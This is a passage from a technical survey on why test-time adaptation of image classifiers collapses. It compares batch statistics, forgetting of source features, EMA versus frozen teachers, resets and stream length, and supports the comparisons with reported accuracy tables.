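With one image per batch, the batch-normalized network's accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two networks did about equally well on sorted images and on single images, as expected if the batch has little effect. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the three networks were also trained differently and the transformer has a different design.

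The averages for group and layer normalization include complete failures on some corruptions. On sorted images, Tent reduced the group-normalized network's accuracy on fog from 33.6% to 1.8%, while raising it on pixelated images from 28.4% to 49.4%. The transformer gained 25 points on defocus blur but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise, a grainy corruption. Class order didn't cause every failure, because the group-normalized network also ended up giving nearly every image the same class on shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise. It adapted without trouble when the noise was at severity 3.

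Niu and colleagues noticed that the gradients grew suddenly as this collapse began and then fell almost to zero. The fall is expected, because the gradient of entropy approaches zero as predictions become nearly certain. They interpreted the spike as a cause of collapse and designed SAR to limit it. SAR skips images whose entropy is above 2.76, which excludes many of those with large gradients. Before each update, it also moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers the model toward regions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. If the average entropy becomes very low, SAR resets the model.

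On images sorted by class, skipping uncertain images raised the group-normalized network's average accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%, and the modified gradient raised it to 37.0%. For the transformer, the two changes raised average accuracy from 47.6% to 54.5%, but accuracy on snow was still 19.7%. Adding resets raised that to 49.1%, which suggests that the model had still been collapsing on snow.

Skipping images also removes many unreliable predictions, so these gains don't show that large gradients caused the collapse. Clipping the gradients is a more specific test because it keeps every image and limits only gradient size. On shot noise, loose clipping didn't prevent collapse. Very tight clipping did, but accuracy was barely higher than without adaptation. Such tight limits shorten most steps, so this result can't isolate the effect of the few largest. Nielen and colleagues later found that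 adapting without the large-gradient images didn't prevent collapse, which also counts against the explanation.

Batch statistics may even protect a model when the classes are well mixed. At the highest severity, with all classes equally likely throughout the stream, Niu and colleagues found that Tent worked well on the batch-normalized ResNet-50 but made the group-normalized one worse than its source model. One possible reason is that batch normalization cancels changes shared by all inputs. If an update in an early layer adds the same amount $c$ to a feature of every image, the batch mean also rises by $c$, and

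$$(x+c)-(\mu+c) = x-\mu$$

A shared push toward one class can then build up only through changes that no later normalization layer removes, such as changes to the final layer's shift. Normalizing with statistics computed within one image generally doesn't cancel a change to a single channel.

NEO (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this benefit for transformers by subtracting the average of the test features. It raised a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% after a single batch of 64 images. The standard version weights all past images equally, so it suits a shift that stays the same. A version for changing shifts uses an exponential moving average, which, like a running average in batch normalization, responds faster only if it gives less weight to older images.

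Murphy and colleagues also report that averaging over images of only one class improved accuracy on the other 999. This is consistent with the example in which a one-class batch erased the class signal. Subtracting the average of class A removes both the signal of class A and the displacement that all classes share. The other classes can benefit from losing the shared displacement without suffering much from the loss of class A's signal.

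Unrepresentative batch statistics can thus explain an immediate loss of accuracy on class-correlated streams or with very small batches, but they can't explain collapse in general, because networks that never compute them also collapse. With all 15 corruptions mixed at severity 3, Tent lowered the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 54.0% to 33.1%, while the batch-normalized version rose from 39.7% to 41.1%.

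## Loss of features learned from the source data

If updates damage a feature that the source model learned from labeled data, the model has no labels in the test stream from which to relearn it, and must produce later pseudo-labels with less information. A tissue classifier that no longer responds to the shape of cell nuclei can't use it to tell tumor from normal tissue, however carefully a method filters its predictions. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that accumulated updates gradually overwrite source knowledge, and treats this as a structural weakness of existing TTA methods. On this view, enough updates can cause a decline even without a biased shift or unrepresentative statistics.

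### Three changes called forgetting

Researchers use "forgetting" for three different changes: the weights move away from their source values, the features stop separating the classes, or the features still separate the classes but no longer fit the readout (the last layer, which turns features into scores).

Suppose the source model's tumor score minus its normal score is 2 for every tumor patch and −2 for every normal patch. If adaptation adds 10 to every difference, the values become 12 and 8, and the classifier labels every patch as tumor. A new readout with its boundary at 10 would still separate the patches perfectly. If adaptation instead shrinks the underlying feature to zero and adds 10, every patch gets 10, and no new readout can separate them. Accuracy on source data is the same in both cases because the classifier gives every patch the same label, tumor.

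To check whether the network has lost features or its readout no longer matches them, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the adapted network, train a new linear classifier on its features using labeled data, and compare its accuracy with that of the existing readout. They can also restore the normalization statistics recorded in training to check whether the weights are sound and only the statistics no longer suit the source data. The table shows the expected results in clear cases.

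| What has changed | Accuracy on source data | Linear probe | Accuracy with restored statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, with the same predictions | unchanged | accurate | unchanged |
| Normalization statistics | lower | often accurate | recovers |
| Fit between features and readout | lower | accurate | still lower |
| Separation of the classes | lower | inaccurate | still lower |

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) uses such probes in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. It also retrains only the last layer on 200 images, 20 per class. As a control, it runs the same test on a model trained on devices that all had similar data. The control is necessary because a probe learns from labels, so it may find information that the original readout never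 used.

*The Entropy Enigma* found that as Tent adapted a model, its feature clusters became tighter but moved away from the positions the last layer was trained on. This looks more like a mismatch between the features and the last layer than a loss of features. But a tight cluster can contain examples from several true classes, so distinguishing the two explanations would require a probe trained on true labels.

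### Source accuracy during long adaptation

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C at the highest severity and then tested it on clean ImageNet images. Tent left the model less accurate on clean images than the original, even when they reset it before each corruption. Without resets, the model's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% after the first three corruptions.

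The model kept adapting during the clean tests, and Tent takes its normalization statistics from the current batch, so unsuitable statistics can't explain the result. The trained scales and shifts must have damaged either the features or their fit with the last layer, but source accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

Later studies find the same trend in other methods. *SloMo-Fast* tested models on data from the initial domain after every adaptation step, and the losses grew steadily for Tent, CoTTA and ROID, which keeps mixing source weights back into the model. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent and SAR kept more of their source accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when they updated only one selected layer and skipped updates on inputs unlike the training data. Because the method makes both changes, the gain doesn't show that training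 fewer layers is enough.

### A penalty on moving important weights

Niu and colleagues designed EATA, whose penalty on departures from the source weights is meant to limit forgetting. For trained weights $\theta_i$ with source values $\theta_i^0$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

The importance $\omega_i$ of each weight comes from a small set of $Q$ unlabeled images that resemble the source data. The source model gives each image $x_q$ a hard pseudo-label $\hat{y}_q$, and the method averages the squared gradients of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$:

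$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x_q,\hat{y}_q)}{\partial \theta_i^0}\right)^2$$

Before adaptation begins, EATA estimates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix once. A large value means that a small change in the corresponding weight would noticeably change the source model's predictions.

Suppose weight A has an importance of 0.1 and weight B has an importance of 0.001. With $\lambda = 2{,}000$, the setting for ImageNet, moving A by 0.1 adds $2{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 2$ to the loss, while moving B the same distance adds 0.02. If the entropy loss has a constant gradient of magnitude 1 for both weights, each weight stops where the penalty's gradient, $2\lambda\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)$, also has magnitude 1. A stops 0.0025 from its source value and B stops 0.25 away. Without the penalty, both would keep moving for as long as the entropy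 gradient lasted.

The estimate can understate the importance of a weight that supports many confident predictions, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the source model is almost certain of a prediction.

Over short runs, the model without the penalty lost some of what it had learned from the source data but classified the new data about as well as the model with it. When the model was reset to its source weights before each corruption, the average error was 51.9% without the penalty and 52.2% with it. In a test on Gaussian noise, accuracy on clean images was much higher with the penalty.

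The penalty matters more on long streams. Lim and colleagues ran both versions on CCC with a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

The penalty doubled accuracy on the medium runs. On the hard runs, final accuracy was below the source model's with or without the penalty. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA on the hard runs, but they used their own implementation because the official code estimates parameter importance from clean ImageNet images, which a deployed system is not supposed to have.

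With a penalty 20 times weaker, accuracy fell to 3.8% on the hard runs but rose from 41.8% to 46.7% on a shorter ImageNet-C stream. A penalty strong enough to slow damage on a hard stream can therefore block useful adaptation on an easier one.

These gains don't show that lost features cause the decline. Holding weights near their source values also keeps the pseudo-labels closer to the source model's and limits how much a bias toward certain classes can grow.

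### Which layers degrade

Lim and colleagues developed ASR, which resets only part of the network when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where they assume damage from wrong labels begins. They took this assumption from earlier work on noisy labels and tested it indirectly by fixing the share of layers that each reset restores. The table gives accuracy in percent on CCC, with ROID as the underlying method.

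| Layers reset, counted from the output | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20% | 49.3 | 40.0 | 16.8 |
| Last 50% | 50.9 | 42.1 | 20.8 |
| Last 80% | 50.7 | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| All | 49.8 | 40.4 | 16.0 |

Resetting half of the layers worked better than resetting a fifth, so harmful changes probably extend beyond the last few layers. Keeping only the earliest fifth of the adapted layers also worked better than keeping none, which suggests that those layers had learned something useful. But all the resets started at the output, and no run reset the first half of the layers and kept the second. The comparison therefore can't show that late layers degrade more than early ones, because keeping any half of the adapted weights might help.

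*When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) compares features layer by layer in a model fine-tuned to outline structures in medical images. The model was not adapting to a test stream. The comparison uses centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two networks represent the same images in the same way. The encoder, which computes features from the image, mostly stayed close to the original. Similarity fell much more in the later parts that produce the outline, partly because one variant trained only those parts.

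### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

How far the weights have moved is a poor measure of damage. For example, a normalization layer's output may pass through a rectifier (which sets negative values to zero), a convolution without a constant term, and then a second normalization layer that uses batch statistics. Multiplying every scale and shift in the first normalization layer by 10 multiplies the inputs to the second by 10, and the second cancels that factor. The weights have moved a long way, but the predictions are the same apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$ in the normalization formula.

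Small changes to a network's features can do great harm if they all favor the same class. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. Suppose the weights for one class all have magnitude 0.05, and adaptation shifts every feature by 0.01 in that class's favor. The class's score then rises by $2{,}048 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 1.0$ for every image. If the other scores stay the same, the class's probability relative to each other class almost triples.

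The clearest real case is Tent, whose accuracy fell to 0% even though all the convolution filters that the network had learned from labeled images were unchanged. By Lim and colleagues' count, methods of this kind train 53,100 of a ResNet-50's 25.5 million weights, or 0.2%.

### Whether forgetting starts the decline

*Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) makes the strongest claim that forgetting is a cause of collapse. It tracks accuracy on the source data while Tent adapts a network to CIFAR-10-W, a long stream that changes gradually, and reports that once a model begins to forget the source data, it also adapts less well to new data. This order suggests that forgetting harms adaptation, but wrong pseudo-labels could cause both declines, and source accuracy might fall first only because the damage shows up earlier on clean images.

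The source model has forgotten nothing before its first update, so any wrong pseudo-labels at that point must come from the distribution shift. Forgetting can contribute to errors only after updates begin, but it can happen even when the pseudo-labels are correct. For example, training only on correctly labeled images of fog could weaken features that matter only in clear weather.

A better test is to update a model for a long time without using its own outputs as targets. Sójka and colleagues did this with a loss that trains the features and leaves the last layer unchanged. After 20 passes through ImageNet-C, the student's average accuracy was 36.9% with a frozen teacher and 22.1% with an EMA teacher. The long run of updates alone evidently did not ruin the features. But a frozen teacher keeps its source features, so its labels don't get worse even if the student forgets. The experiment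 therefore doesn't rule out that forgetting makes a decline worse once it has begun.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) adapted walking policies under increasingly severe disturbances, guided by a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is. When the robots returned to flat ground, performance immediately recovered to its original level. The paper attributes this to updates that mainly affected behavior in the disturbed conditions. Updates are less confined to particular conditions in an image classifier whose inputs all share the same normalization weights.

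### Whether a collapsed model can recover

Hoang and colleagues claim that a collapsed model cannot recover without a full reset. This is partly true by definition, because a model that later recovered would not have counted as collapsed. Lim and colleagues say that recovery without a reset is nearly impossible. They reason that networks often settle in sharp minima that ordinary gradient steps rarely leave, and that collapse is even harder to escape.

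Entropy minimization gives a more specific reason why a collapsed model does not recover. If the model assigns every input to class A with a probability of 0.99, each update still pushes it weakly toward A. This is consistent with tests by Niu and colleagues, in which Tent's accuracy stayed at zero even when it returned to undamaged photographs and kept minimizing entropy on them.

If the features survive, another rule might do better. In the example with score differences of 12 and 8, subtracting the average over a balanced batch restores 2 and −2 without the old weights. But if every patch has a difference of 10, subtracting the average gives zero for all of them. Rebuilding the readout from pseudo-labels doesn't solve this problem either. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes an earlier method, T3A, that replaces each class's weights with an average of the test features the model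 assigned to that class. If the model no longer predicts a class, that class has no features to average.

In practice, most remedies return some or all of the weights to earlier values. *AETTA* (2024) lists several, from resetting after every batch to the safeguards in SAR and CoTTA, and adds one that resets when its estimate of the model's accuracy drops. Not all of the old weights are necessary. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation*, watch for a rapid increase in how often predictions change between successive versions of the model. They then replace the weights with a mixture:

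$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{source}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{F}{F+F_{\min}}$$

Here $F$ is the current rate of change, weighted by confidence, and $F_{\min}$ is its lowest value so far. If predictions are changing three times as fast as at the minimum, the source weights make up 75% of the mixture. This method reached 43.7% accuracy on the medium CCC runs, against 38.9% for full resets at fixed intervals, but the resets differed in both timing and size. Like Lim and colleagues' partial resets, it is designed to act before collapse is complete, so its success doesn't show that a fully collapsed model could recover if its weights still made up a quarter of the mixture.

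Restoring the source weights helps only if they work well on the current data. Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of full resets on the hard CCC runs lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by an average of 11.6 points, because the adapted weights had been better than the source weights. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also warns that returning to the source model can do harm when severe corruption has made its predictions unreliable.

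Averages of recent weights carry a different risk, because they can include corrupted weights. ASR pulls the model toward an average of its earlier adapted weights, and when Lim and colleagues delayed the resets, that average included more corrupted weights. They tested 20 passes through four corruptions, with EATA without its penalty as the underlying method. A long delay reduced accuracy on the last pass from 39.1% to 28.1%, below the 35.8% that the same method reached without any resets. A shorter delay had almost no effect on last-pass accuracy, which was 39.0%.

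Restoring a model's good weights doesn't remove the cause of the damage. Wang, Tong and colleagues tried resets at four arbitrary points in a long run of RPL, a method that trains a model on its own pseudo-labels, and found no lasting improvement over not resetting.

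## Whether collapse needs labels from the updated model

A frozen teacher still gives wrong labels. In fog, it may call a certain kind of dog "cat" from the first image to the millionth, but the student can't make that mistake more common. If the student's accuracy still declines, then wrong labels can cause the decline without feedback. *DMT* (2020), a paper on semi-supervised learning, had already distinguished labels assigned once before training, whose errors stay the same, from labels that a model reassigns as it learns, whose errors can build up.

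### Fixed labels in the batch of ten

Take the earlier batch of ten, with seven predictions of A and three of B at 0.6, and suppose a frozen teacher supplies those labels at every step. The average push on the shared shift $b$ is then

$$\frac{7 - \sum_i p_A(x_i)}{10}$$

The first four steps are the same as when the student labels its own inputs, and after them the student predicts A for all ten. The self-labeling student then gives itself ten A labels, so $b$ keeps rising. With the frozen labels, $b$ stops at about 0.71, where the student's probabilities of A add up to seven. The student still gets three inputs wrong according to the teacher's labels, but it never becomes confident about them.

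Fixed labels can therefore do damage, but only up to a limit in this small model. On a real stream, the corresponding pattern would be a loss of accuracy that levels off rather than growing with every pass.

### Why averaging delays the feedback

An EMA teacher lies between these two cases. Substituting its update rule into itself $n$ times, as Sójka and colleagues do, gives

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta^n\,\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i$$

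where $\theta_0$ stands for the source weights. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, their share $\beta^n$ is only 0.005% after 10,000 steps. Almost all of the teacher then consists of weights that the student had during the last few thousand updates.

Averaging makes noise in the student's weights about 45 times smaller in the teacher, if the noise is independent from step to step. But if the student moves by the same amount in the same direction at every step, the teacher eventually moves just as fast, $\beta/(1-\beta) = 999$ updates behind. Errors that many inputs share produce this kind of steady drift, so the teacher's labels still go wrong, though later than the student's would.

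Sójka and colleagues then argue that the errors must compound. They split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error due to wrong labels. In their account, the error enters the teacher, the worse teacher gives worse labels, and the next error is larger. The equations show that errors reach the teacher, but not that they grow. Whether they grow also depends on how well the correct part of each update repairs them. Nor does the vanishing share of $\theta_0$ prove that the teacher moves far from the source model, because every student state is itself the source weights plus some change. If those changes stay small, the teacher stays close to the source model, however long the stream.

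### Freezing the teacher

Their experiments provide the evidence that feedback matters. They took one loss each from CoTTA and from AdaContrast, another TTA method with an EMA teacher, and left out everything else in those methods, including resets. CoTTA's consistency loss moves the student's class probabilities toward the teacher's for an altered copy of the same image. AdaContrast's contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images.

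The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a student ResNet-50 adapted with each loss, using either an EMA teacher at $\beta = 0.999$ or a frozen teacher. The test streams were one pass through ImageNet-C at the highest severity, 20 passes through the same data, and a medium CCC run.

| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
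| Consistency, EMA teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, EMA teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The choice of teacher made little difference after one pass. With an EMA teacher, the decline began after the second pass when using the consistency loss and after the third when using the contrastive loss.

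The consistency result is weaker evidence than it looks. A ResNet-50 that recomputes its normalization statistics for each batch but never changes its weights scored 31.4% on the repeated stream and 27.3% on CCC, almost exactly the same as the student of the frozen teacher. Freezing the teacher prevented the decline, but the student's weight updates had on average brought no improvement that could be lost. With the contrastive loss, the student of the frozen teacher did about five points better than the network with fixed weights on both streams, so the weight updates kept helping without the decline.

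As Sójka and colleagues describe it, the contrastive loss also uses no class labels, and it leaves the last layer unchanged from source training. The student still got worse with an EMA teacher. Feedback can therefore pass through the features alone, since the teacher's features are the student's targets. Self-reinforcing errors in pseudo-labels are one form of a more general problem, in which the updated model supplies its own targets, whether these are labels, features or something else.

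### The same change in four complete methods

Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL, a variant of CoTTA that adds a penalty based on the source weights. They tested each method on five long streams with two batch sizes, which made 40 combinations. Accuracy fell at least a point below the source model's in 21 combinations with the original EMA teachers and in three with frozen teachers. Those three all used batches of 10 images. These results are accuracies, so they don't show how often classes disappeared from the predictions.

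The next table gives average accuracy in percent over 20 passes, with 64 images per batch. In the last column, each method updates the student's normalization statistics from the test stream as usual but keeps all weights fixed.

| Method and data | EMA teacher | Frozen teacher | Fixed student weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 18.8 | 40.4 | 30.4 |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 52.8 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
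| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 13.2 | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| PETAL, ImageNet-C | 36.8 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| AdaContrast, CIFAR-10-C | 81.8 | 85.4 | 77.9 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 56.0 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 82.3 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| PETAL, CIFAR-10-C | 56.3 | 78.8 | 79.1 |

CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C nearly follows the pattern in the batch of ten. With a frozen teacher, its accuracy was 68.6% over one pass and 68.3% over 20. Learning from these fixed labels lowered accuracy by more than ten points compared with not learning at all, but the entire drop occurred in the first pass. With an EMA teacher, accuracy was 82.2% over one pass but averaged only 56.0% over 20.

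However, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on ImageNet-C and by 11.0 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The EMA version of CoTTA was the most accurate method tested on both streams. Sójka and colleagues attribute the drop to the frozen teacher, which can't improve and so keeps the student too close to the source model. An updated teacher can evidently keep improving its labels for 20 passes, so feedback alone doesn't always make a model decline.

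They also varied $\beta$ on the repeated ImageNet-C stream. The second column below shows the lag behind a steadily moving student, calculated with the formula above.

| $\beta$ | Lag in updates | AdaContrast accuracy | CoTTA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 5.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 18.8% | 52.8% |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 | 25.6% | 55.1% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 38.6% | 50.9% |
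| 1 (frozen) | – | 40.4% | 35.4% |

Teachers that follow the student closely did worst with both methods, as the feedback explanation predicts. For CoTTA the best teacher was a slow one, but how slow it has to be depends on the length of the stream. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA with $\beta = 0.9999$ averaged 78.3% over 20 passes, well above the frozen version. When the stream went on to 100 passes, its accuracy fell below the frozen version's. (The appendix gives CIFAR-10-C as the data for this longer run, while the main text gives ImageNet-C.)

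The teacher's update rate can also vary during the stream. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an error of 57.5% with a varying momentum on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption, compared with 70.2% with a fixed one. Sójka and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which the teacher follows the student for one pass and then freezes. On ImageNet-C, this raised CoTTA's accuracy from 35.4% to 45.0% and RoTTA's from 32.9% to 36.1%, but lowered AdaContrast's from 40.4% to 38.4%. The frozen weights therefore don't have to be the source weights. A teacher that has picked up the student's errors during one pass can still work if it then stops updating.

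### Lost answers and narrower features

Average accuracy can hide the errors that adaptation introduces, because new correct answers may outnumber the lost ones. The negative flip rate, the share of inputs that only the source model gets right, measures just the losses. If the source model classifies 18 of 100 images correctly, and the adapted model gets 40 right but misses 6 of those 18, accuracy rises by 22 points and the negative flip rate is 6%.

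Averaged over the four methods, the rate stayed level on every data set with frozen teachers and rose on most of them with EMA teachers. For CoTTA, the rate rose from pass to pass even on the streams where CoTTA did best. Sójka and colleagues take this as a sign that CoTTA would eventually fail there too, which is plausible but is an extrapolation. The rate on ImageNet-C can't exceed the source model's 18.0% accuracy, so a model could get wrong everything the source model got right and still be more accurate overall.

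Their other measure concerns the features. They took 150 images, computed the student's features for each, and found the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how much the features vary along each of a set of independent directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2. If one of them has 90% of the total, it falls to 1.4.

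Excluding CCC, the EMA versions fell below the source model's accuracy in six cases with batches of 64. In four of these, the effective rank dropped sharply, by about half in some runs, and in the other two it dropped slightly. Frozen teachers kept it higher. This links feedback to the loss of features, since a student that follows its own teacher ends up representing images along fewer directions. But a low rank doesn't always come from feedback. VCR, Gopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* that fog lowered the effective rank of a detector's features before any adaptation, and that training with an ordinary EMA teacher partly restored it.

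### Failures with a frozen teacher

A high learning rate can make a student collapse even when its teacher is frozen. At ten times the default rate, the accuracy of RoTTA with a frozen teacher fell from 32.9% to 4.1% on ImageNet-C, far below the source model. At 50 times the default, also with frozen teachers, CoTTA fell to 17.3%, while AdaContrast still reached 32.7%. Such failures are weak evidence about label noise, because steps that are too large also fail with perfect labels. On the loss $\frac{1}{2}ax^2$, a step of size $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta a)\,x$, so repeated steps make $|x|$ grow without limit once $\eta a$ exceeds 2.

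The "frozen" teacher was also only partly frozen, because its normalization statistics kept adapting to the test stream while its weights stayed fixed. When Sójka and colleagues fixed the statistics at their source values as well, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 40.4% to 24.8% for AdaContrast, and to 17.6% for CoTTA and 16.2% for RoTTA, just below the source model. The main comparison therefore isolates feedback through the weights, and its good results depend on a teacher that still adjusts to each new corruption through its normalization statistics.

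Freezing the teacher is a cleaner test in networks without batch normalization, because nothing in the teacher then changes. Sójka and colleagues ran a vision transformer through 20 passes of ImageNet-C, with learning rates tuned for the original methods on a single pass. The source model's accuracy was 39.8%. All four methods scored lower than that with EMA teachers, at 33.9% to 38.4%, and scored 39.4% to 43.5% with frozen teachers. In a group-normalized network on CIFAR-10-C, freezing the teacher raised CoTTA from 16.5% to 61.6% and PETAL from 15.0% to 52.8%, but the source model scored 67.3%. With frozen teachers, both students still became less accurate than they were at the start, even though they could not influence their teachers. Noise in the targets is enough to reduce accuracy, at least at those learning rates, although feedback made the drop several times larger.

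### Fixed and true labels elsewhere

Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, show the same instability when they adapt without source data. In *Periodically Exchange Teacher-Student for Source-Free Object Detection*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) observed that when an EMA teacher's performance crashed, the student's then crashed too. Neither heavier averaging nor less frequent teacher updates solved this. Their solution includes a second teacher, whose weights stay fixed for a period and are then swapped with the student's.

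VCR compared update schedules while adapting a detector from clear street scenes to foggy ones. An EMA teacher updated at every step reached a mean average precision, the usual detection score, of 44.0%, compared with 46.2% for a frozen teacher and 47.4% for one updated once per epoch. With the momentum of 0.999 used there, a teacher updated once per epoch is still 98% source weights after 20 epochs, so the best schedule kept the teacher nearly frozen.

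*Align and Distill* (2024) found the opposite on the same pair of data sets. Its detector scored 51.9% without adaptation, 52.9% with labels fixed before training, 53.8% with the student as its own teacher and 63.5% with an EMA teacher. The results probably differ because conventional domain adaptation keeps labeled source images in the training data, so true labels correct the student at every step and the teacher can improve along with it. According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), true labels for a few of the inputs can also stabilize adaptation on test streams. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that labels generated in advance by a fixed model kept self-training stable in language models too.

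None of these comparisons fully separates feedback from label quality, because freezing a teacher also stops its labels from getting worse. An experiment could separate them by recording the labels an EMA teacher gives while its student declines, then training a second model on those labels from the source weights. The second model would get the same labels without influencing them. If it declined just as far, feedback would do harm only by making the labels worse. If it declined less, part of the harm would come from labels that match the model's own current mistakes.

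Feedback alone is not enough to cause a decline. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe entropy minimization as a teacher that updates instantly, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$, the strongest feedback possible. But in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, the accuracy of Tent, which minimizes entropy, rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Sójka and colleagues also ran AdaContrast with no teacher, so the student supplied all its own targets. At 1/200 of the default learning rate, it averaged 36.6% over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, twice the source model's accuracy. With a learning rate ten times higher, it averaged 23.0%.

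## How stream length, step size and class order decide the outcome

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 256 batches without resetting the model and found no sign of collapse. The stream cycled through six corruptions at the highest severity, 32 batches at a time. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when that corruption returned. A network that only recomputed its normalization statistics scored 72.46% both times, which suggests that the same images came back. Tent's gain therefore can't come from easier images, but it may come partly from earlier training on the same images.

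The paper doesn't give the batch size for this stream. Its main experiments used 200, but here it was probably 64. Thirty-two batches of 64 contain 2,048 images, and every accuracy reported for this stream matches a whole number of images out of 2,048. For example, 72.46% is 1,484 images. Thirty-two batches of 200 contain 6,400 images, and no whole number of those rounds to 72.46%. The full stream probably had about 16,400 images. Hoang and colleagues' 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C contain 3 million images, or about 47,000 batches of 64, which is 183 times as many updates.

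EATA was stable too, but it hardly adapted, so errors had little chance to accumulate in its weights. Over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, its accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points. A likely cause is one of its filters, which skips an image if the predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. When that average is spread evenly over $C$ classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{C}$. This is 0.03 for 1,000 classes but 0.32 for 10, so a threshold that works on ImageNet rejects almost everything on CIFAR-10.

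On CCC, Press and colleagues found that Tent failed almost completely. The two experiments differ in nearly every condition that could matter.

| | 256-batch stream | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 256 | about 117,000 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | SGD, 0.00025 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Source model's accuracy | 56.5% (all 15 corruptions) | 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% (easy, medium, hard) |
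| Change in the data | new corruption every 32 batches | small change every 16 to 78 batches |
| Tent's accuracy | no decline | 3.9%, 1.4% and 0.5% |

### Number of updates

Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to single corruptions using EATA without its penalty. Accuracy peaked after about 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. If Tent behaves similarly on CIFAR-10-C, a test of 256 updates would end at about the point where accuracy might start to fall.

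The same method looked stable on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, averaging 43.8% accuracy over about 11,700 updates. On the medium CCC runs, which are ten times as long, it averaged 1.1%. Press and colleagues describe the medium runs at the middle speed as roughly equal to the ImageNet-C stream in difficulty and rate of change, so length is the main difference, though CCC also blends corruptions and changes them gradually.

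Lim and colleagues repeated both tests. They got nearly the same result on the shorter stream, 43.6%, but a different one on the medium CCC runs, 19.0%, with large differences between runs. A model's accuracy is close to zero after it collapses, so its average over a long run depends mostly on when it collapses. Small differences in implementation may make the collapse happen much earlier or later without changing the results of short tests.

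The number of passes through a stream is a poor measure of the number of updates. Lim and colleagues' 20 passes through four ImageNet-C corruptions use only 5,000 images per corruption, or about 6,250 updates at 64 images per batch. Over that stream, the accuracy of EATA without its penalty rose from 30.6% on the first pass to 35.8% on the last. Over 20 passes through four visual domains of a 109-class data set, it fell from 41.2% to 34.2%, close to the source model's 32.5%. Lim and colleagues suggest that models may collapse sooner when there are fewer classes. Sójka and colleagues also found long-run declines on renditions and other visual domains, so the problem isn't limited to artificial corruptions.

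### Learning rate

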